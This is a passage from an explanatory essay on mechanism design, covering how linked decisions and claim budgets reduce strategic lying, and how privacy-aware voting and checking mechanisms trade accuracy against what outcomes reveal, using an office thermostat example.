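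The budget sometimes forces people to say something false. If both days matter greatly to Ana, she still has to say "little" about one of them. When people are as truthful as the budget allows, a quarter of their claims are false over two days, about 9% over 20 days, and 2.5% over 250. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from people's incentive to lie becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosened a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness but confirmed that the share of false claims still shrinks towards zero.

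The idea has also worked in the laboratory. *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2008) describes a voting game in which participants overwhelmingly exaggerated their preferences when nothing linked the decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism proved effective against this. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) discuss a simpler relative, *storable votes*, in which each person has a fixed number of votes to spread over several decisions as they like, so the designer doesn't have to specify how often anyone should feel strongly.

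A learner that uses Jackson and Sonnenschein's budget has to know how often a person's needs are strong, and its estimate can be wrong. If an illness makes the temperature matter greatly to Ben on 15 days out of 20, a budget of ten strong claims forces him to understate his need on five of them. He could ask for a larger budget, but so could someone who wasn't ill, so the learner would have to check. Real needs also don't vary independently from day to day, so a cold week can use up a month's strong claims.

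Rationing also doesn't prevent Ana's lie in the three-person office. Her ideal is 20 degrees every day, so she can't be expected to state 14 on some days and 23 on others. Budgets suit preferences whose strength varies between decisions, such as how much someone wants the office heated on a given day. Even then, the learner has a list of the days that mattered most to each person, which may itself be revealing.

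### Lying to stay private

So far, Ana has lied only to change the temperature. Suppose instead that a medical treatment makes her prefer 20 degrees, and that her thermostat log would reveal the treatment. Having someone read the log would be as bad for her as 10 units of discomfort. The learner checks only statements that stand out from the others, so she can avoid a check by stating 23 like her colleagues. The office will then be at 23 and she will lose 9, which is less than the 10 she would lose from having her log read.

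If the learner checks unusual statements with probability p, her loss from telling the truth is 4 + 10p. When checks are perfect, a rate of four in nine is enough to deter exaggeration, and her loss is about 8.4, so she tells the truth. A less accurate check requires a rate of 60%, which raises her loss to at least 10, so she states 23 instead. The extra checking makes an honest person lie, and the learner won't notice because her statement looks like everyone else's.

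Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, give a simpler example. Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he prefers rye or wholewheat. Bob wants the bread he likes but doesn't want Alice to know which it is. If he answers at random, Alice learns nothing about his preference, but half the time he gets the wrong bread.

People gain from answering honestly only if their answers affect the decision, but the more an answer affects the decision, the more the decision reveals about the answer. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) gives a solution for a vote between two options. The mechanism adds a random number to the margin of victory, with large numbers less likely than small ones, and announces only the winner. If Ana's vote doesn't change the result, it doesn't change what anyone learns from the result,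 so she loses nothing by being honest. If it does change the result, she gets the option she prefers, and the noise keeps her loss of privacy small. Honesty is best for Ana if the value she places on getting her preferred option is at least twice the harm from the largest loss of privacy that any result could cause her.

If the result is worth €4 to each voter and the privacy cost is at most €20 times ε, then ε can't be more than 0.1. Chen and colleagues proved that, on average, the number of people who get the result they voted for falls short of the maximum by less than 1/ε, which is ten when ε is 0.1. A shortfall of ten hardly matters in a company of 10,000, but in an office of three the random number would usually be larger than the margin of victory.

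The vote therefore needs a low ε, while the thermostat check needs a high one. Keeping the check's false alarms at 1% required an ε of 3.8. If Ana valued the privacy of her log as much as these voters value the privacy of their votes, a single check could cost her up to €76 in lost privacy.

No mechanism can guarantee honesty from people who put an unlimited value on privacy. Nissim and colleagues therefore design mechanisms that make honesty the best choice for people whose concern for privacy is below a threshold. In a large population, that can be nearly everyone. For the rest, the mechanisms limit what the outcome reveals, including whether someone is above the threshold. Being above it can itself be sensitive, because people may value privacy more when they have something to hide. If the office learner let Ana opt out of checks because of her treatment, it would also have to hide from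 her manager that she had opted out.
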